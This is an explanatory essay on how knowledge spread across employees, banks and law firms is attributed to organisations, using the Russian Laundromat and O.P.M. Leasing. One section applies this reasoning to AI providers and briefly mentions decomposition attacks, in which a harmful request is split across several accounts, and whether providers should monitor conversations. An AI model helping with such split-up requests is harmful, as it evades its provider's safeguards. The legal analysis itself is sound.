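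### Information that nobody has put together

Diamantis thinks both sides have missed a distinction between information and knowledge. Someone who receives $1.61, $2.37 and $0.96 has all the information needed to work out whether the total reaches five dollars, but does not know that it comes to $4.94 until they add it up.

He applies this to a bank whose customer withdraws $5,500 in cash from a teller at one branch and another $5,500 from a teller at a second. A third employee knows that the bank must report cash totals above $10,000. Taken literally, the doctrine attributes these three facts to the bank, but not the conclusion that it must file a report, because nobody has drawn it. A court that attributes that conclusion to the bank does more than add up what its employees know, and if it attributes every conclusion that follows from their knowledge, it treats the company as logically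 omniscient.

A computer can easily do the missing addition that Diamantis concentrates on. It is harder to establish that the same person made both transactions, especially if one went through a relative's account. Since April 1987, the Treasury's regulation has required a bank to treat several cash transactions as one if it "has knowledge" that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a day. The bank in the example must therefore report if having the records counts as having knowledge, but not if someone has to connect the transactions first.

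The problem would be worse for a law firm. Suppose one lawyer learns that a client's company belongs to a minister's nephew, a second notices that the purchase money is coming from an unrelated country, and a third thinks the price is too high. If a court added up what they know, it would find that the firm knew three facts, each with possible innocent explanations, but this would not show that the firm knew its client was laundering money. Even someone who knew all three facts might have grounds only for suspicion, just as twelve weak clues in the earlier calculation gave a probability of only 29%. A firm must also sometimes keep one team's files from another to protect clients whose interests conflict, so it may have a duty not to combine what its lawyers know.

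Diamantis would let courts treat information as knowledge more readily when the company could have put it together easily and similar companies do so. Elliott would ask whether the company's internal controls could take in the information the law required it to act on. This test works best for a duty such as cash reporting, where the law specifies what a bank must look for. For a general crime such as fraud, Elliott suggests looking at other firms' best practices and at how easily the company could have changed its controls. Both tests depend largely on what a company should have noticed, which brings them close to the negligence standard the Bank of New England complained about.

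### A provider that stores every conversation

None of these decisions settles what an AI provider knows about its users' conversations, but their reasoning can be applied to that question. Courts describe the doctrine as adding together what a company's employees know, so a stored conversation that no employee has read adds nothing to the company's knowledge. The fragments of a decomposition attack could therefore be in one provider's records, under three different accounts, without the provider knowing of any of them.

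A court could attribute those fragments to the provider by treating stored text as knowledge, or by treating the model that answered the requests as if it were an employee. Either step would mean that the provider knew everything its users had typed. If the court also assumed that the provider had drawn every conclusion that followed from that text, it would be treating the provider as close to omniscient.

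The collective knowledge doctrine is unnecessary once people at the provider have looked at a user's conversations. The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI was aware of a British Columbia woman's conversations with ChatGPT and considered reporting her to the authorities months before she committed a mass shooting. The company knew about those conversations in the ordinary sense, whatever it should have done about them.

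Knowledge alone would still not make a provider guilty. The Bank of New England had a specific legal duty to report, and whether it acted wilfully depended on how it treated that duty. A provider's liability would likewise depend on what the law required it to do with its knowledge and, for many crimes, on what it intended.

Diamantis's test could make a provider responsible for more of its records over time. Comparing accounts takes a lot of labor if people have to read the conversations, but much less if a language model can do it. As comparison became easier and more common among providers, a court would have more reason to treat the fragments as known. Respondeat superior, by contrast, discourages monitoring, because a provider that builds a monitor and has staff read its alerts gives prosecutors more knowledge to attribute to it. A provider might also have a good reason not to look,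 since most of the conversations belong to innocent people who expect privacy.

Even the broadest version of the doctrine combines only the knowledge held within one organisation, so it would not cover parts of a scheme that an organiser had sent to a second provider.

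## Money passed through hundreds of banks: the Russian Laundromat

Large-scale money launderers usually spread a scheme over banks in several countries. They use layering, which means moving illicit money through a series of accounts, companies or countries to hide its origin. Unlike structuring, which keeps each payment small, layering can involve enormous payments. Each bank often sees only the steps immediately before and after its own.

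The Russian Laundromat moved about $20.8 billion out of Russia in this way between 2010 and 2014. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, exposed the scheme in 2014. In 2017 it traced where the money had gone, using bank records that it and the Russian newspaper Novaya Gazeta had obtained.

How much of the money came from crime is unclear. A Latvian finance ministry official called the money "either stolen or with criminal origin", according to The Guardian's *British banks handled vast sums of laundered Russian money* (2017). OCCRP's *The Russian Laundromat Exposed* (2017) says only that some of it may have come from fraud against the Russian treasury, rigged state contracts, or evasion of taxes and customs duties.

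### A debt that nobody disputed

The organisers needed a reason for Russian companies to send huge sums abroad, and they got one from the courts of Moldova. OCCRP's *The Russian Laundromat* (2014) describes a typical transaction:

1. Two shell companies, often British ones with owners hidden behind companies in Belize, signed a contract in which one lent the other between $100 million and $800 million. No money changed hands, and the same person probably owned both.
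2. Russian companies guaranteed the loan. A Moldovan citizen was almost always involved as well, which gave the organisers access to Moldovan courts.
3. The borrower refused to repay, so the guarantors became liable.
4. The lender sued in Moldova, where a judge certified the debt and ordered the guarantors to pay.
5. The Russian companies paid the money into an account that a court bailiff had opened at Moldindconbank, a Moldovan bank.
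6. The bailiff passed it on to the lender's account at Trasta Komercbanka, a bank in Latvia and therefore inside the European Union.

The lender in the first case, in October 2010, was a British company called Valemont Properties. It sued two Russian companies and Andrei Abramov, a young Moldovan who had just finished his civil aviation studies. A judge ordered them to pay. The two companies sent billions of roubles to Moldova, and Valemont received the money in pounds.

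Over three years, more than 20 judges in 15 courts issued over 50 such orders, for a total of about $20 billion. Moldova's economy produced less than $8.5 billion in 2013. The courts worked fast because nobody contested the claims. According to the German Marshall Fund's *Massive Russian Financial Flows Through Moldova Show Small Jurisdictions Matter*, they issued the orders within five days of the application. UA.News' *Billions of dollars were laundered through Moldova, and seven judges escaped punishment* adds that a simplified procedure let judges decide without summoning the parties or holding an open hearing. The procedure spares honest creditors a trial over a debt that the debtor admits, but here it meant that no opposing party was there to tell the judge that the loan was fake.

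The judges were gatekeepers too, and the organisers divided the work among them. Valeriu Gîscă, who issued five of the orders, told OCCRP he did not know that other judges in Moldova were making similar rulings. That may be true, but his five orders alone totalled $2.1 billion. The council that oversees Moldova's judges later concluded that judges had relied on documents nobody had properly authenticated.

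### What each bank saw

At least 19 Russian banks sent money into the scheme. Each saw a customer with a court order to pay a foreign creditor, which is a strong reason for a transfer. Russian banks also have to check the grounds for sending currency abroad. Russian prosecutors say the organisers gave the banks papers with false information about the purpose and legal basis of the payments, according to Ziarul de Gardă's *Veaceslav Platon a fost condamnat la 24 de ani de închisoare*.

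A bank should know roughly what its customer's business is, even if it doesn't have to retry the customer's lawsuit. These customers were companies that existed only on paper. One of them, Proffstandart, shared liability for half a billion dollars with four other defendants, and its majority shareholder lived in his grandparents' house in a small Moldovan town. Even without knowing about the other lawsuits, Proffstandart's bank had reason to ask why such a company had guaranteed the loan and where it had found the money to pay.

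Some of the Russian banks probably did not want to know about the scheme. Russian Land Bank alone wired more than $9.7 billion to Moldindconbank, nearly half the total. OCCRP's *What is a Laundromat?*, which covers this scheme and three similar ones, says that criminals partly owned some of the banks directly involved. In September 2014, The Moscow Times reported that Russian and Moldovan investigators suspected 21 banks of involvement, some of which had already lost their licences.

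Moldindconbank saw money arrive in a bailiff's account under a court order. A court officer's account makes money look respectable, much as a lawyer's client account does, and bailiffs collect debts every day, though not normally in sums like these. Nearly $17 billion, about twice Moldova's annual output, passed through the account of one bailiff, Svetlana Mocan. The companies that had invented the debts also held accounts at Moldindconbank. Like the casino that Ratzlaf owed money to, the bank could see nearly the whole scheme from its own records.

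Records that OCCRP obtained later showed that about $8 billion left directly from Moldova and nearly $13 billion went through Latvia. OCCRP had at first believed that all the money went on to Trasta. Trasta saw its customers collect debts that a court had certified, which would have looked reasonable if it had happened only once. But the same customers then paid for many kinds of goods that had nothing to do with lending. In the schemes OCCRP has studied, a company might claim to trade in computers and soon afterwards in food, and its account might fill and empty on the same day. The bank that holds such an account can see these signs on its own.

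Moldindconbank and Trasta were probably not merely deceived. The organisers sent many strange transactions through the same two banks for more than three years, which would have been reckless if they had expected either bank to object.

The scheme had 21 core companies, registered in the UK, Cyprus and New Zealand, and 112 bank accounts in eastern Europe. Between 2011 and 2014 the core companies sent money on in 26,746 payments to accounts in 96 countries. If these payments account for the whole $20.8 billion, the average was about $780,000. The recipients included 5,140 companies, according to an OCCRP figure cited by the German Marshall Fund. OCCRP mentions only "dozens of banks", but with so many recipients there may well have been hundreds.

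A receiving bank saw a transfer from a bank inside the EU, sent by a company registered in a respectable country, with an invoice or a line of text to explain it. It did not see the Moldovan court order or the Russian guarantor. It also handled only a small share of the money. HSBC handled more than any other British bank, $545.3 million, mostly through its Hong Kong branch, but that was under 3% of the total. The British banks and foreign banks with London offices that The Guardian examined handled $738.1 million between them, in 1,920 transactions.

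Many of the payments were for real goods. Samsung and Ericsson received Laundromat money, and so did Millfield, an English boarding school, for a pupil's fees. OCCRP notes that many recipients were legitimate merchants and that accepting the money was not wrong in itself.

### Processing payments for another bank's customers

Payments from Trasta to the receiving banks often passed through another bank that neither the sender nor the recipient had chosen. A small bank in Riga usually cannot settle US dollar payments itself, so it opens an account with a larger bank, called its correspondent, which makes those payments for the small bank's customers. Banks also use correspondents for other currencies. In a related scheme, a Lithuanian bank needed them for euro payments because Lithuania had not yet adopted the euro (Insurance Journal, 2019).

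The correspondent's customer is the smaller bank. The correspondent has usually never met the people whose money it moves, and may know little more about a payment than the names, the amount and a short description. It relies on the smaller bank to have checked those people. If the smaller bank is careless or corrupt, the correspondent still gives its payments access to the world's main currencies.

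According to The Guardian's *German bank that loaned US$300m to Trump*, Deutsche Bank was Trasta's correspondent until 2015 and provided dollar services for Trasta's Russian clients. Deutsche Bank could see that a small Latvian bank was sending very large sums for companies outside Latvia, and could ask who owned them, though it could not have seen the fake loans.

Deutsche asked such questions of another client, FBME, a bank run from Cyprus, according to an order by the New York State Department of Financial Services (2020). FBME sometimes refused to disclose in writing who owned its corporate customers, saying that local law forbade it, so Deutsche knew that it would not always learn who the owners were. Deutsche rated FBME's Cyprus branch eight or nine out of ten for risk, and from 2008 identified 826 suspicious transactions that referred to the bank. It still processed 478,379 dollar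 transactions for FBME, worth more than $618 billion.

Deutsche was also slow to stop serving the Estonian branch of Danske Bank. It cleared more than $267 billion for the branch between 2007 and 2015, according to OCCRP's *Deutsche Bank Fined for Dealings with Epstein and Money Laundering Banks*. BloombergQuint's *Danske, Deutsche Ignored Estonia Risks in Lucrative Setup* reports that Deutsche pulled out more than five years after its own staff had warned of money laundering there.

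A correspondent bank that cannot tell which of another bank's customers are criminals can only refuse individual payments or end the relationship. Ending it may also leave honest customers, such as a Latvian exporter, unable to receive dollars. That risk justifies asking questions before acting, but it hardly justifies continuing for years after getting unsatisfactory answers.

### Whether a few clicks would have been enough

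Paul Radu, OCCRP's executive director, argues in *The World's Laundromats* (2017) that the big international banks could have known about the scheme. Compliance staff, he writes, needed "only a few clicks in public databases" to find that the British companies sending millions of dollars a day belonged, on paper, to poor people from Moldova, Ukraine, Russia and elsewhere. These people were nominal owners, listed in company records on behalf of someone else.

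OCCRP interviewed several nominal owners in 2014. Abramov said he had worked for four months for a Ukrainian whose surname he could not remember. He picked up packages of documents at Chișinău's main bus station, sent them on to Russia, and earned $100. Evgheni Vîborov, a delivery driver, said he had once bought a company in Moscow and never imagined that it was involved in a lawsuit over half a billion dollars. Proffstandart's shareholder, Ruslan Siloci, seems to have known more. He said clients had found him "for the transfers" and that there had been many others like him.

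But these men were connected with the Russian guarantors, not with the British companies whose payments reached the big banks. The published evidence about who owned those companies is thinner. KSL's *Report reveals details of $21 billion money laundering plan* notes that OCCRP's reporters called the core companies' directors and shareholders fake without providing evidence. A search would also have produced a name without showing that the person was poor. If the shareholder was a company in Belize, the search would probably have ended there. Britain introduced its register of the people who really control companies only in 2016, after the scheme had closed.

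Radu's argument is stronger if the aim was only to find out that something was wrong. Seabon, a British company that a management firm ran from an office near London's City Hall, filed accounts in 2013 reporting an income of £1, but it was involved in transactions worth $9 billion. Anyone who received a large payment from Seabon and looked it up would have had reason to ask for an explanation, even without knowing who owned it.

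The receiving banks did not necessarily have to look up Seabon. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British banks, requires them to consider the risk their own customers present, and Seabon was presumably a customer of Moldindconbank or Trasta. Millfield's bank knew the school well and could hardly have discovered the scheme from what looked like a payment of school fees. If banks investigated every unfamiliar company that pays a school or a shop, they would delay a great many honest payments to find a few bad ones.

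This defence is much weaker when the recipient was a shell company. In many of the cases The Guardian examined, the money went to offshore companies with anonymous owners and no known source of wealth. These companies were the receiving bank's own customers, so a bank that did not know who owned them had failed to ask before it opened the account. It could have found out without any information from Latvia or Moldova.

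Some receiving banks may also have had better evidence than they realised. The records describe one $500,000 payment as being for "notebooks", but it bought fur. If the money went straight to a furrier, the furrier's bank had records of both the false description and its customer's real trade. The furrier would have known more than the bank, because it knew who had ordered the furs and could see that a different company had paid for them.

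None of the banks disputed that the records were authentic, and all said they had strict policies against money laundering. HSBC added that public bodies and private companies each hold information the other needs. L Burke Files, a financial investigator, said that most of the transactions he saw called for much closer checks, because of "the repeated pattern" as well as the individual payments. But The Guardian had shown him records collected from many banks, and a bank that received only three of the payments might not have seen a pattern.

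Honest customers meanwhile found the banks' checks burdensome. When the House of Commons discussed the story in March 2017, one MP who had gone through the checks just to keep an existing account open wondered how anyone could launder money through a British bank, and concluded that banks were treating compliance as box-ticking (Parallel Parliament, 2017).

### Penalties and prosecutions up to 2026

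Latvia closed Trasta in 2016 for breaking anti-money-laundering rules. Russia had already shut Russian Land Bank, and in 2015 police arrested its director, Alexander Grigoriev, in a different case. He denied wrongdoing.

British regulators were slower. The press had first reported the scheme in 2014, but in the Commons in 2017 the minister, Simon Kirby, said only that the authorities would look into any new information. Asked what the FCA had done about the scheme since it came to light, he said it had carried out a number of investigations. According to Rolfe's *FCA investigate British banks' role in Russian money laundering scheme "Laundromat"*, the FCA said it would investigate any evidence it received.

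Deutsche Bank learned of its part in the scheme from OCCRP's reporting, not from its own systems, as the lawyer Emily Benson (2019) points out. Its internal investigators thought there was a good chance that American and British regulators would act, according to Bloomberg's *Deutsche Bank Internal Report Sees Laundering Risk*. Deutsche paid penalties in these years for other failures. In May 2017 it agreed to pay the Federal Reserve $41 million over weak transaction monitoring in its US operations. In 2020 it paid New York $150 million over its dealings with FBME and Danske's Estonian branch and its accounts for the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. German prosecutors dropped their investigation of its dealings with Danske for lack of evidence, though Deutsche was fined €13.5 million for filing other suspicious activity reports late, according to the law firm Willkie (2020).

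Like the banks, the police in each country held only part of the evidence. Moldovan police asked Russia where the money had come from but did not find out. Two Russian investigators visited Chișinău in September 2014, carrying consecutively numbered passports issued the day before, but the Moldovans said they learned nothing useful from the visit. Radu says that frustration with Russia was the main reason someone handed the bank records to reporters.

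Moldova prosecuted the judges involved, but slowly. According to UA.News, courts found seven of 14 guilty, and none went to prison because the time limit for punishing them had passed. Popa (2024), in *Un fost judecător scapă de pușcărie prin prescripție, în dosarul Laundromat*, describes one who had ordered $200 million to be paid on the basis of unauthenticated papers. His trial opened in June 2017, the year the time limit expired, and lasted almost seven years, partly because the defence kept asking for judges to be replaced.

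Another judge, Iurie Hîrbu, argued that his orders had to be presumed lawful because nobody had appealed against them, but both sides of each lawsuit were part of the scheme and so had no reason to appeal. A trial court acquitted him in 2023, but an appeal court found him guilty in December 2025, again too late to punish him. He lost his post in March 2026, according to Ziarul de Gardă's *Judecător din dosarul „Laundromat”, găsit vinovat de Curtea de Apel*.

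Moldovan prosecutors accuse the businessman Veaceslav Platon, who held shares in Moldindconbank, of organising the scheme. In 2023, a Moscow court sentenced him in his absence to 20 years in prison for illegally moving money out of Russia, and a second conviction later raised the total to 24 years. Vladimir Plahotniuc, a Moldovan politician whom Russian prosecutors name as Platon's accomplice, received 19 years in Moldova in April 2026 for a separate bank fraud. The Insider's *Kremlin-linked Moldovan billionaire Vladimir Plahotniuc handed 19-year prison term in Chisinau* reports that he plans to appeal and that three more cases against him are open.

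British police arrested Platon in London in March 2025 at Moldova's request, and a court released him on £330,000 bail that July, according to Timpul's *Noi detalii despre extrădarea lui Veaceslav Platon*. At his extradition hearing in July 2026, he said Moldova's government wanted to remove him as a political threat and take his bank shares. The government's lawyers denied this. Moise (2026), in *Veaceslav Platon contestă extrădarea din Marea Britanie*, reports that the hearing was due to resume in November, after which the court would set a date for its decision.

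## A fraud carried from one law firm to the next: O.P.M. Leasing

The organisers of the Laundromat used many banks at once. A fraudster can also use gatekeepers one after another, so that each new one doesn't know what the last one learned. O.P.M. Leasing Services, a New York company that leased computers to big businesses, changed law firms in 1980 in the middle of a fraud and went on borrowing against false leases with the new lawyers' help.

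Mordecai Weissman founded OPM in 1970 and ran it with his brother-in-law, Myron Goodman. The initials stood for "other people's money", although the owners sometimes said they stood for "other people's machines", according to Quimbee's *In re O.P.M. Leasing Services, Inc*, a case summary for law students.

### What the lenders and the lawyers saw

OPM borrowed money to buy a computer, leased it to a customer such as Rockwell International or General Motors, and gave the lender both the machine and the lease as security. The customer's rent repaid the loan, so the lender cared mainly about the lease. If it was genuine, a company like Rockwell was in effect paying the debt.

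OPM attracted customers with better terms than its competitors offered, and its losses grew. From 1972 it forged and altered leases, overstated the rent, invented computers and pledged the same lease to several lenders. A lender holding one of these leases saw an ordinary loan backed by a well-known company and could not tell when another lender held the same lease.

OPM's lawyers, Singer, Hutner, Levine & Seeman, saw much more. Singer Hutner became the company's outside general counsel in 1971. According to the bankruptcy judge, Lifland (1981), in *Matter of OPM Leasing Services, Inc.*, it wrote legal opinions and prepared the leasing, financing and closing papers. A legal opinion is a letter from a lawyer vouching that a transaction is legally sound, often written for the other side. The lawyer usually takes the facts from the client, and so can write a careful opinion about a forged lease.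 Singer Hutner closed dozens of fraudulent loans and earned about $7.9 million in fees from OPM.

If the firm had closed two loans against the same lease, a lawyer could have discovered this by comparing the files. A forged signature was harder to spot, but the firm could have asked the customer to confirm the machine, the rent and the length of the lease. That would have delayed an honest leasing company by a few days at most.

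Singer Hutner also had a reason to be suspicious. In March 1980 OPM pleaded guilty over a cheque-kiting scheme, in which it used the delay in clearing cheques to spend money it did not have. It had run the scheme through a Louisiana bank that Weissman and Goodman controlled. Weinfeld (1981), a district judge, noted in *In Re OPM Leasing Services, Inc* that Singer Hutner had represented the two men over their majority stake in a Louisiana bank.

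Quimbee describes substantial evidence that the partner at the firm who had brought in OPM's business eventually became a knowing participant in the fraud. Under the reasoning in *Bank of New England*, a court could treat the whole firm as knowing what he knew, though his colleagues may have known much less.

### Three months of closings after a confession

In June 1980 Goodman confessed certain past frauds to another Singer Hutner partner. The firm hired outside lawyers to advise it on its ethical duties. It kept closing loans for OPM without checking the facts behind them, while Goodman played down the scale of what he had done. Some of these new loans were also fraudulent.

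Goodman had in effect shown his lawyers only another part of the scheme. Because he admitted only to past frauds, they could still believe that the next transaction was honest. But that belief now depended on the word of a man who had just admitted to fraud, and the firm could have checked it by contacting the customers named in the leases.

It is less clear that the firm was wilfully blind in the *Global-Tech* sense, because merely failing to ask may not count as a deliberate step to avoid finding out.

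*Testimony of Prof. Susan P. Koniak* (2002), given to the U.S. Senate, set out a broader test for when a lawyer is likely to be in serious legal trouble: the client is breaking the law, the lawyer has enough facts to work this out with reasonable care, and the lawyer either helps or fails to step in despite a duty to do so. Singer Hutner seems to have met that test from June 1980 at the latest. Koniak accepted that some fraudsters can fool a room full of experienced lawyers, but by that June Goodman had already revealed some of his wrongdoing.

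The firm had few people inside OPM to turn to. Weissman and Goodman owned all of OPM through a parent company, so the firm had no honest shareholder to warn. One of the firm's lawyers sat on OPM's board, but only until August 1980.

In September the firm voted to resign, with its ethics advisers' approval. It misleadingly described the parting as a mutual decision with OPM. The advisers also said that the firm could not ethically warn OPM's next lawyers that Goodman might use them to finance further frauds. Those lawyers then unwittingly helped close six more fraudulent loans.

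The scheme collapsed in February 1981, when a forged signature on a Rockwell lease was discovered. The fraud totaled more than $200 million. Goodman was sentenced to 12 years in prison and Weissman to 10, and five other employees also went to prison.

### Why the next lawyers started with nothing

The new lawyers saw a large leasing company with famous customers and a plausible reason for changing counsel. A search might have turned up the guilty plea from March, which would have justified hard questions but did not show that any lease was false. The most useful evidence, Goodman's confession, stayed with the firm that had heard it. A user banned by an AI provider gains a similar advantage by opening a new account.

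New York's Code of Professional Responsibility then required lawyers to keep a client's secrets even after they stopped acting for the client, but let them reveal a client's intention to commit a crime. The advice to keep silent therefore depended on treating Goodman as someone who had committed crimes and might commit more, not as someone who intended to. This was a cautious reading, given that he had deceived lenders for years and still needed their money.

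The duty of confidentiality did not require the firm to call its resignation mutual. It could have refused to discuss the matter. A refusal might have alarmed the new lawyers, but only if they thought a firm with nothing to hide would have answered. They would have had no reason to think so if every firm refused to discuss every former client.

A new firm can get round this problem by asking the client to let the old firm speak freely, since a client can always waive confidentiality. Goodman would have had to agree and risk exposure, or explain why he refused. Honest clients sometimes refuse too, perhaps because of an embarrassing fee dispute, so a refusal would not have proved fraud, but it would have given OPM's new lawyers good reason to check a lease before closing a loan on it.

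### What the firm had to tell the trustee

OPM filed for bankruptcy protection on 11 March 1981. Its creditors alleged fraud, and the court appointed a trustee, James Hassett, to run the company and investigate it. In April he asked Singer Hutner for everything it knew about its work for OPM. The firm replied that it wanted to cooperate but had to keep its former clients' secrets, even from the trustee now running OPM, until a court ruled on the question.

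Weissman and Goodman wanted the files to stay closed under attorney-client privilege, the right to keep confidential communications with a lawyer out of legal proceedings. They argued that only Weissman could waive OPM's privilege, because he controlled all the votes in its parent company.

Lifland ruled against them on 10 June 1981 and ordered the firm to give Hassett its information and documents in confidence. The attorney-client privilege belonged to the company. Its management can change, so an officer who talks to the company's lawyer cannot count on the company to keep the conversation secret for his benefit.

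Weinfeld affirmed the order on 23 July. He held that a bankrupt company's privilege passes automatically to its trustee, who alone decides whether to use or waive it. If former managers could veto that decision, they would be using the company's privilege against its interests. The two men kept their right not to incriminate themselves and the privilege covering their personal legal affairs.

A federal appeals court affirmed the order in 1982 on a narrower ground. Eginton (1982) wrote for the court in *In Re O.P.M. Leasing Services, Inc* that OPM had no directors or officers left, so only the trustee could exercise the privilege. The Supreme Court later settled the general question in *Weintraub*, holding that the trustee of a bankrupt corporation can waive the corporation's privilege over earlier communications (New York Law Journal, 2016).

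A trustee can therefore put together what a company told each of its successive law firms. This came too late for OPM's lenders, because Hassett took over only after the company had collapsed.

### Disowning an opinion without explaining why

Hassett's report on the fraud came out on 25 April 1983, according to New York Legal Ethics' *Enron Debacle*. Koniak says the report detailed how much OPM's lawyers had known about the fraud and helped with it.

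That August the American Bar Association (ABA), the main national association of American lawyers, adopted its *Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (1983). The rules have no binding force, but most states adopt them in some form (Dorf 2001, *Debate Over an ABA Legal Ethics Rule Underscores Lawyers’ Competing Obligations*). They were stricter about secrecy on financial crime than the Code that had governed Singer Hutner. A lawyer could reveal a client's planned crime only if it was likely to cause imminent death or serious injury, so a lawyer could not reveal a forged lease to protect a lender. The rules did also let lawyers reveal confidences to collect a fee or answer an accusation.

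The official comment on the rule offered a partial way out. A lawyer must withdraw if the client will use the lawyer's services to further a crime or fraud. The comment added that the lawyer may tell others of the withdrawal and may "withdraw or disaffirm any opinion, document, affirmation, or the like". Lawyers call this a noisy withdrawal. *The Notice of Withdrawal and the New Model Rules of Professional Conduct* (Rotunda, 1984) likened it to waving a red flag.

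Suppose Singer Hutner had written to OPM's lenders in September 1980 to say that it had resigned and no longer stood by its opinions on their loans. The letter would not have mentioned Goodman's confession. But law firms rarely disown their opinions on a whole series of loans, and any lender who received it would probably have checked its lease or called its own lawyers.

A notice that a law firm has resigned, with no reason given, is much weaker evidence of fraud. Companies change lawyers over fees, conflicts of interest and personal quarrels. If lenders treated every change as a sign of fraud, they would make it expensive for honest companies to leave a bad law firm.

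A noisy withdrawal also warns mainly the people who relied on the old opinions. A new lender or law firm has received nothing that the old firm could take back, so it learns of the problem only if someone passes on the news or the old firm notifies it directly. The comment allowed such a notice but did not require one.

### The exceptions of 2003

Confidentiality was the most contentious issue in the ABA's long revision of these rules around the turn of the century, according to Snyder's *The Battle Over the Legal Ethics Confidentiality Rule in the United States*. The ABA's delegates rejected an exception for financial fraud in 2001, a few months before Enron collapsed, but approved one in August 2003.

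They added two exceptions, which apply only if the client used the lawyer's services to further the wrong. A lawyer may now reveal information to prevent a client's crime or fraud that is reasonably certain to do substantial financial harm to someone else, or to prevent, reduce or repair such harm after the client has committed the crime or fraud. According to a course outline from NYU School of Law, the first exception requires that the client "is using or has used the lawyer's services".

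The words "has used" mean that the 2003 rule also covers a firm that has already resigned. Singer Hutner had closed loans that OPM had not repaid, so it could have told those lenders about the false leases. It could also have warned the next law firm if it reasonably believed that Goodman was continuing the same fraud and that a warning was necessary to stop him. The case for a warning would have been weaker if he had started a new kind of fraud in which Singer Hutner had played no part.

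The exceptions permit disclosure but do not require it. A separate rule requires a lawyer to disclose an important fact when silence would assist a client's fraud and the confidentiality rule allows disclosure. But a firm that has resigned and disowned its opinions can usually say that it is no longer assisting the fraud.

### The frauds that secrecy may prevent

In 1983 the American Bar Association argued that confidentiality protects the public as well as the client. It reasoned that people who trust their lawyers to keep secrets ask for advice earlier and tell them more, which gives the lawyers a chance to talk them out of breaking the law. The ABA said that lawyers know from experience that "almost all clients follow the advice given".

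Suppose that 100 clients are each planning a fraud. If lawyers had to keep silent, 40 of the clients would tell a lawyer, and 30 of those 40 would take the lawyer's advice and stop. Now suppose that lawyers may warn victims, and that a warning always works. Every client who still tells a lawyer is stopped, either by advice or by a warning, but some clients no longer tell. The new rule prevents more frauds than the old one only if more than 30 of the original 40 still tell a lawyer.

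More generally, an exception reduces fraud only if the share of clients it silences is smaller than the share who would have ignored the advice. If 95% of clients follow advice, an exception that silences 10% of clients increases fraud. If only half follow advice, an exception that silences 40% still reduces fraud.

The ABA gave no figures for either share, and good figures would be hard to get. A fraud that a client abandons after talking to a lawyer leaves no public record, so cases like OPM make secrecy look worse than it is. But lawyers' experience is also a poor guide, because clients who deceive their lawyers don't tell them so. The example also counts all frauds equally, though clients who ignore their lawyers may commit the largest ones.

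Secrecy achieved little in OPM's case. Goodman confessed to frauds he had already committed, and the firm's advice did not stop him from committing more. But if he had feared that the firm would disclose his confession, he might have said nothing in June 1980. The firm might then have kept representing him without even the partial warning it received, and the lenders would probably have been no better protected.

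The limits of the 2003 exceptions should also reduce their effect on honest clients. A company that asks a lawyer for help with a past mistake keeps its full protection under these exceptions if it did not use that lawyer in the mistake. Clients have the most to fear if their lawyer has already worked on the transaction. Some of these clients are honest too, and may worry that a nervous lawyer will mistake an aggressive but lawful deal for a fraud.

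### What the old firm may tell the new one today

What a lawyer may reveal about a client depends on the state. New York, where OPM had its offices, did not copy the ABA's exceptions when it adopted new rules in 2009. Its lawyers may reveal information to prevent a client from committing a crime, and may withdraw an opinion that others still rely on if it was based on false information or the client is using it to further a crime or fraud. California has traditionally been stricter, allowing disclosure only to prevent crimes likely to cause death or serious injury.

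| Rules | Frauds the client has already committed | Crimes the client plans to commit through new lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Code in force in 1980 | Secret, if the lawyer learned of them in confidence | May reveal the client's intention |
| ABA model rules, 1983 | Secret, but the lawyer may disown earlier opinions | Secret, unless imminent death or serious injury is likely |
| ABA model rules since 2003 | May reveal to prevent or repair substantial financial harm, if the client used the lawyer's services | May reveal to prevent substantial financial harm, on the same condition |
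| New York since 2009 | Secret, but the lawyer may withdraw an opinion others still rely on | May reveal to prevent the crime |

Borrowing against forged leases is a crime as well as a fraud, so a New York firm in Singer Hutner's position could now warn its successor if it reasonably believed that the client was going to do it again. The ABA's 2003 rules would allow the same warning if the client had used the old firm in the scheme. In either case, the firm may reveal only what it reasonably believes necessary. A short warning to check OPM's leases with the customers before relying on them might have been enough.

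None of these rules requires the old firm to warn the new one merely because a former client has changed lawyers. A cautious firm may still say nothing, for fear that the former client will sue if its suspicion proves wrong, so the new firm cannot take silence as reassurance. The ABA's rules now require the new firm to make its own checks before accepting the work, and it can also ask the client to release the old firm from confidentiality.

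## Legal work divided among several firms at once: Enron and 1MDB

O.P.M. Leasing's fraud continued because its new lawyers did not know what the old ones knew. Big companies ordinarily use many law firms at the same time, often for good reasons such as expertise in tax or shipping, or lower fees. The energy trader Enron employed about 250 lawyers of its own, and when it went bankrupt in December 2001 it listed more than 400 outside firms that had represented it. Joseph Dilg, the managing partner of its main law firm, gave these figures at a March 2002 hearing, published as the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *The Financial Collapse of Enron* (2002).

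Most of those firms probably never saw anything suspicious. The few that worked on the transactions behind the collapse saw much more.

### Loans recorded as sales

Enron wanted to borrow money without recording the debt, and to report what it borrowed as cash from its ordinary business, according to ABA Journal's *Enron Lawyers in the Hot Seat*. It did this through special purpose entities, which are companies or partnerships formed for a particular transaction. The bankruptcy court's examiner, Batson (2003), in *Final Report of Neal Batson, Court-Appointed Examiner*, describes a common type, known as a FAS 140 transaction after an accounting standard:

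1. An Enron subsidiary "sold" an investment to a special purpose entity, which borrowed 97% of the price.
2. An Enron subsidiary promised to pay the principal and interest on that loan.
3. Enron guaranteed the promise.

On paper the entity owned the investment, but Enron still bore nearly all the risk and had to repay the loan. Enron was in effect borrowing against the investment while reporting a sale. By 30 September 2001 it owed $2.1 billion through these transactions. It owed another $4.8 billion through "prepays", in which it took money for commodities that it would deliver later and cancelled the price risk with a matching contract, so that only a loan remained. Prepays supplied all of the $1.2 billion in operating cash flow that Enron reported for 1999.

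Enron also dealt with two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that its chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, managed and profited from. They took part in hedges, including the Raptors, that were supposed to protect Enron if its investments lost value. The hedges depended on Enron's own shares and cash, so Enron was in effect insuring itself. When the investments and Enron's share price both fell, the company put in another 12 million shares, worth more than $600 million.

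### Who did the legal work

| Lawyers | Their part |
|---|---|
| Vinson & Elkins, Enron's main law firm | About 66 special purpose transactions from 1997 to 2001, many of the deals with Fastow's partnerships, and advice on disclosure |
| Andrews & Kurth | 28 FAS 140 transactions, the early reversal of 15 of them, and at least 24 legal opinions |
| Lawyers in Enron's finance unit | Day-to-day legal work on the special purpose entities and Fastow's partnerships |
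| Rex Rogers, associate general counsel | Enron's filings with the securities regulator |
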